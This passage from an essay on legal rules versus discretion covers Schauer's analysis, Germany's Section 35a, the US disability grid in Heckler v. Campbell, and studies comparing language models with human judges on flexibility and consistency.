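One reason to follow the rule anyway is that people who look for exceptions make mistakes. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 20 of every 1,000 cases. Officials who are free to depart from it correct 15 of these but also depart wrongly in 30 of the other 980. With the five errors they failed to correct, that makes 35 mistakes, compared with 20 if they had always followed the rule. If they had departed wrongly only ten times, the total would have been 15, which is better than following the rule. The case for a fixed procedure therefore depends partly on how well the available officials spot exceptions. Rules also let people plan, and they keep power away from officials whom the legislature does not trust with it.

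This comparison assumes that the errors are about equally serious. A legal system might accept many small billing errors to prevent one murderer from inheriting.

Schauer also accepted that an official may set a rule aside when the reasons against applying it are strong enough. To notice such reasons, whoever applies the rule must look briefly at facts the rule doesn't cover. A human official can do this even if she follows the rule nearly every time, but a program can use only the facts in the record.

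### Where Germany and the United States draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion here means a choice between legal consequences. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, as in marking exams, and courts review such judgments only to a limited extent.

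The section therefore bars computers from exercising discretion, but it allows them to apply some vague terms. German courts fully review how authorities apply most such terms, which leaves the authorities no margin of assessment. Someone must still decide how the program should apply these terms.

Section 35a also has no exception for clear rules that give unjust results. Section 24 of the same Act helps a little, because it requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports, even if the automated procedure would not have asked for them. But the authority still needs a legal basis for giving those facts any effect.

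The United States disability programme decides each claim in two steps. An official assesses the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. A published table, known as the grid, then shows whether someone with that profile counts as disabled. The table replaced case-by-case testimony from vocational experts on whether suitable jobs existed.

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, claimed benefits for a back condition and high blood pressure. According to the Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983), an administrative law judge found that Campbell, who was 52, could no longer work as a maid but could still do "light work". The grid classed a person with her age, work capacity, limited education and unskilled work history as not disabled. She argued that the agency should have to identify particular jobs she could do.

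In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the agency. The Court accepted that the law calls for individual hearings, but held that an agency may still settle some classes of issues by general rules. One such issue is which jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer is the same for every claimant. The Court also held that claimants have enough procedural protection if the agency has fairly tested such facts while making the rules.

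The grid works much like the $h$ in the definition. If Campbell had been 55 and the other entries had stayed the same, the grid would have classed her as disabled, and she could have checked this by hand. But the agency may use the grid to decide a claim only if it describes the claimant accurately. If she has a limitation that the grid leaves out, such as depression or poor eyesight, the grid serves only as a framework for an official's decision. Officials also must not apply the age bands mechanically in borderline cases, so they may treat a claimant a few weeks short of 55 as if she were 55.

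These exits are useful, but each returns part of the decision to a person whose actual reasons may be hidden. The grid also did not remove judgment from Campbell's own case, because the result depended on the finding that she could do light work, which the grid took as an input.

### Do language models keep the flexibility?

A language model given the whole file in *Riggs* would at least have the poisoning in its input, but the poisoning might not change its decision.

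Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with GPT-4o in place of the judges. They compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges and of law students who had decided the same appeal. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but the defendant's character did not. The judges had been swayed by the defendant's character rather than by precedent.

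Posner and Saran then tried to make the model more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by a language model and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That claim goes too far, because they had tested only one model on one case.

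In a second experiment, published in 2026, Posner and Saran used a lawsuit over a car accident. Participants acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Wyoming has a firm rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, they apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time under both. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture by Posner. However, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the expected legal answer as an error, and a judge applying a loose standard may have been using the freedom it gives.

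Posner thinks the models' consistency may be a weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. But sympathy is a poor substitute for equity. The court in *Riggs* relied on a principle it could state openly and apply to later cases, while the judges in the war crimes experiment responded to something they did not mention and probably had no legal right to consider. A judge may be right to ignore a defendant's charm. Neither experiment tested a case like *Riggs*, where following the rule gives a result most people would find outrageous.

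Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. In these cases, a legal rule conflicted with the just outcome. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, a better result than Posner and Saran got. With a model like this, the agency has something close to a choice between two fixed procedures.

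*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) found more flexibility in experiments that asked 115 people and four language models whether someone had broken an everyday rule, such as a ban on vehicles in a park. Sometimes the rule's wording and purpose conflicted, as when a blind man brings a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. Both wording and purpose influenced the people and all four models, even in scenarios written after the models' training data ended. These models seemed less rigid than the ones Katz and Zamir tested, perhaps because deciding whether a diner broke a house rule is much less formal than deciding a lawsuit.

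Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested newer models on real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that argued from unsupported grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three each model's outcome most resembled. These are the results for 128 cases, converted from percentages:

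| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

When the four commercial models missed, they usually erred towards rigidity, which fits Posner and Saran's results. But they did not miss often, so they seem able to reach the outcomes that courts reach after weighing the circumstances. The figures may overstate this ability, because the cases come from publicly released recordings. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but some of the cases may still have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right sentence in 85 per cent of cases, which is surprisingly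 high for a decision on which judges often differ.

Models can also respond to things they should ignore. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they were wronged. The effect was larger in the models than in people. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (The Laboratorium, 2025), the results of asking models to interpret legal texts are "brittle and arbitrary".

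Consistency also does not mean that a model has found the right answer. Another model might give a different answer just as consistently. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment. On his view, an agency that picked a model could also be taking a side in the old debate over whether a contract is a promise to be kept or an option to perform or pay. Coan and Surden (2024) similarly argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models cannot eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law.

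*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the paper treats closeness to the average as a sign of accuracy. But if the goal is to match the average, a published table of average sentences would do so at least as well, and the reasons given for each sentence would accurately describe how it was chosen.

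Free-form models therefore have some of the flexibility that encoded rules lack, but an agency cannot count on them to use it when needed. The agency would also lose any guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones behind the decision. Posner doubts that they are. For close calls, he told his audience, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". But people can only argue about a coin flip if the judge admits to it, and the judges in the war crimes experiment did not mention what had swayed them.
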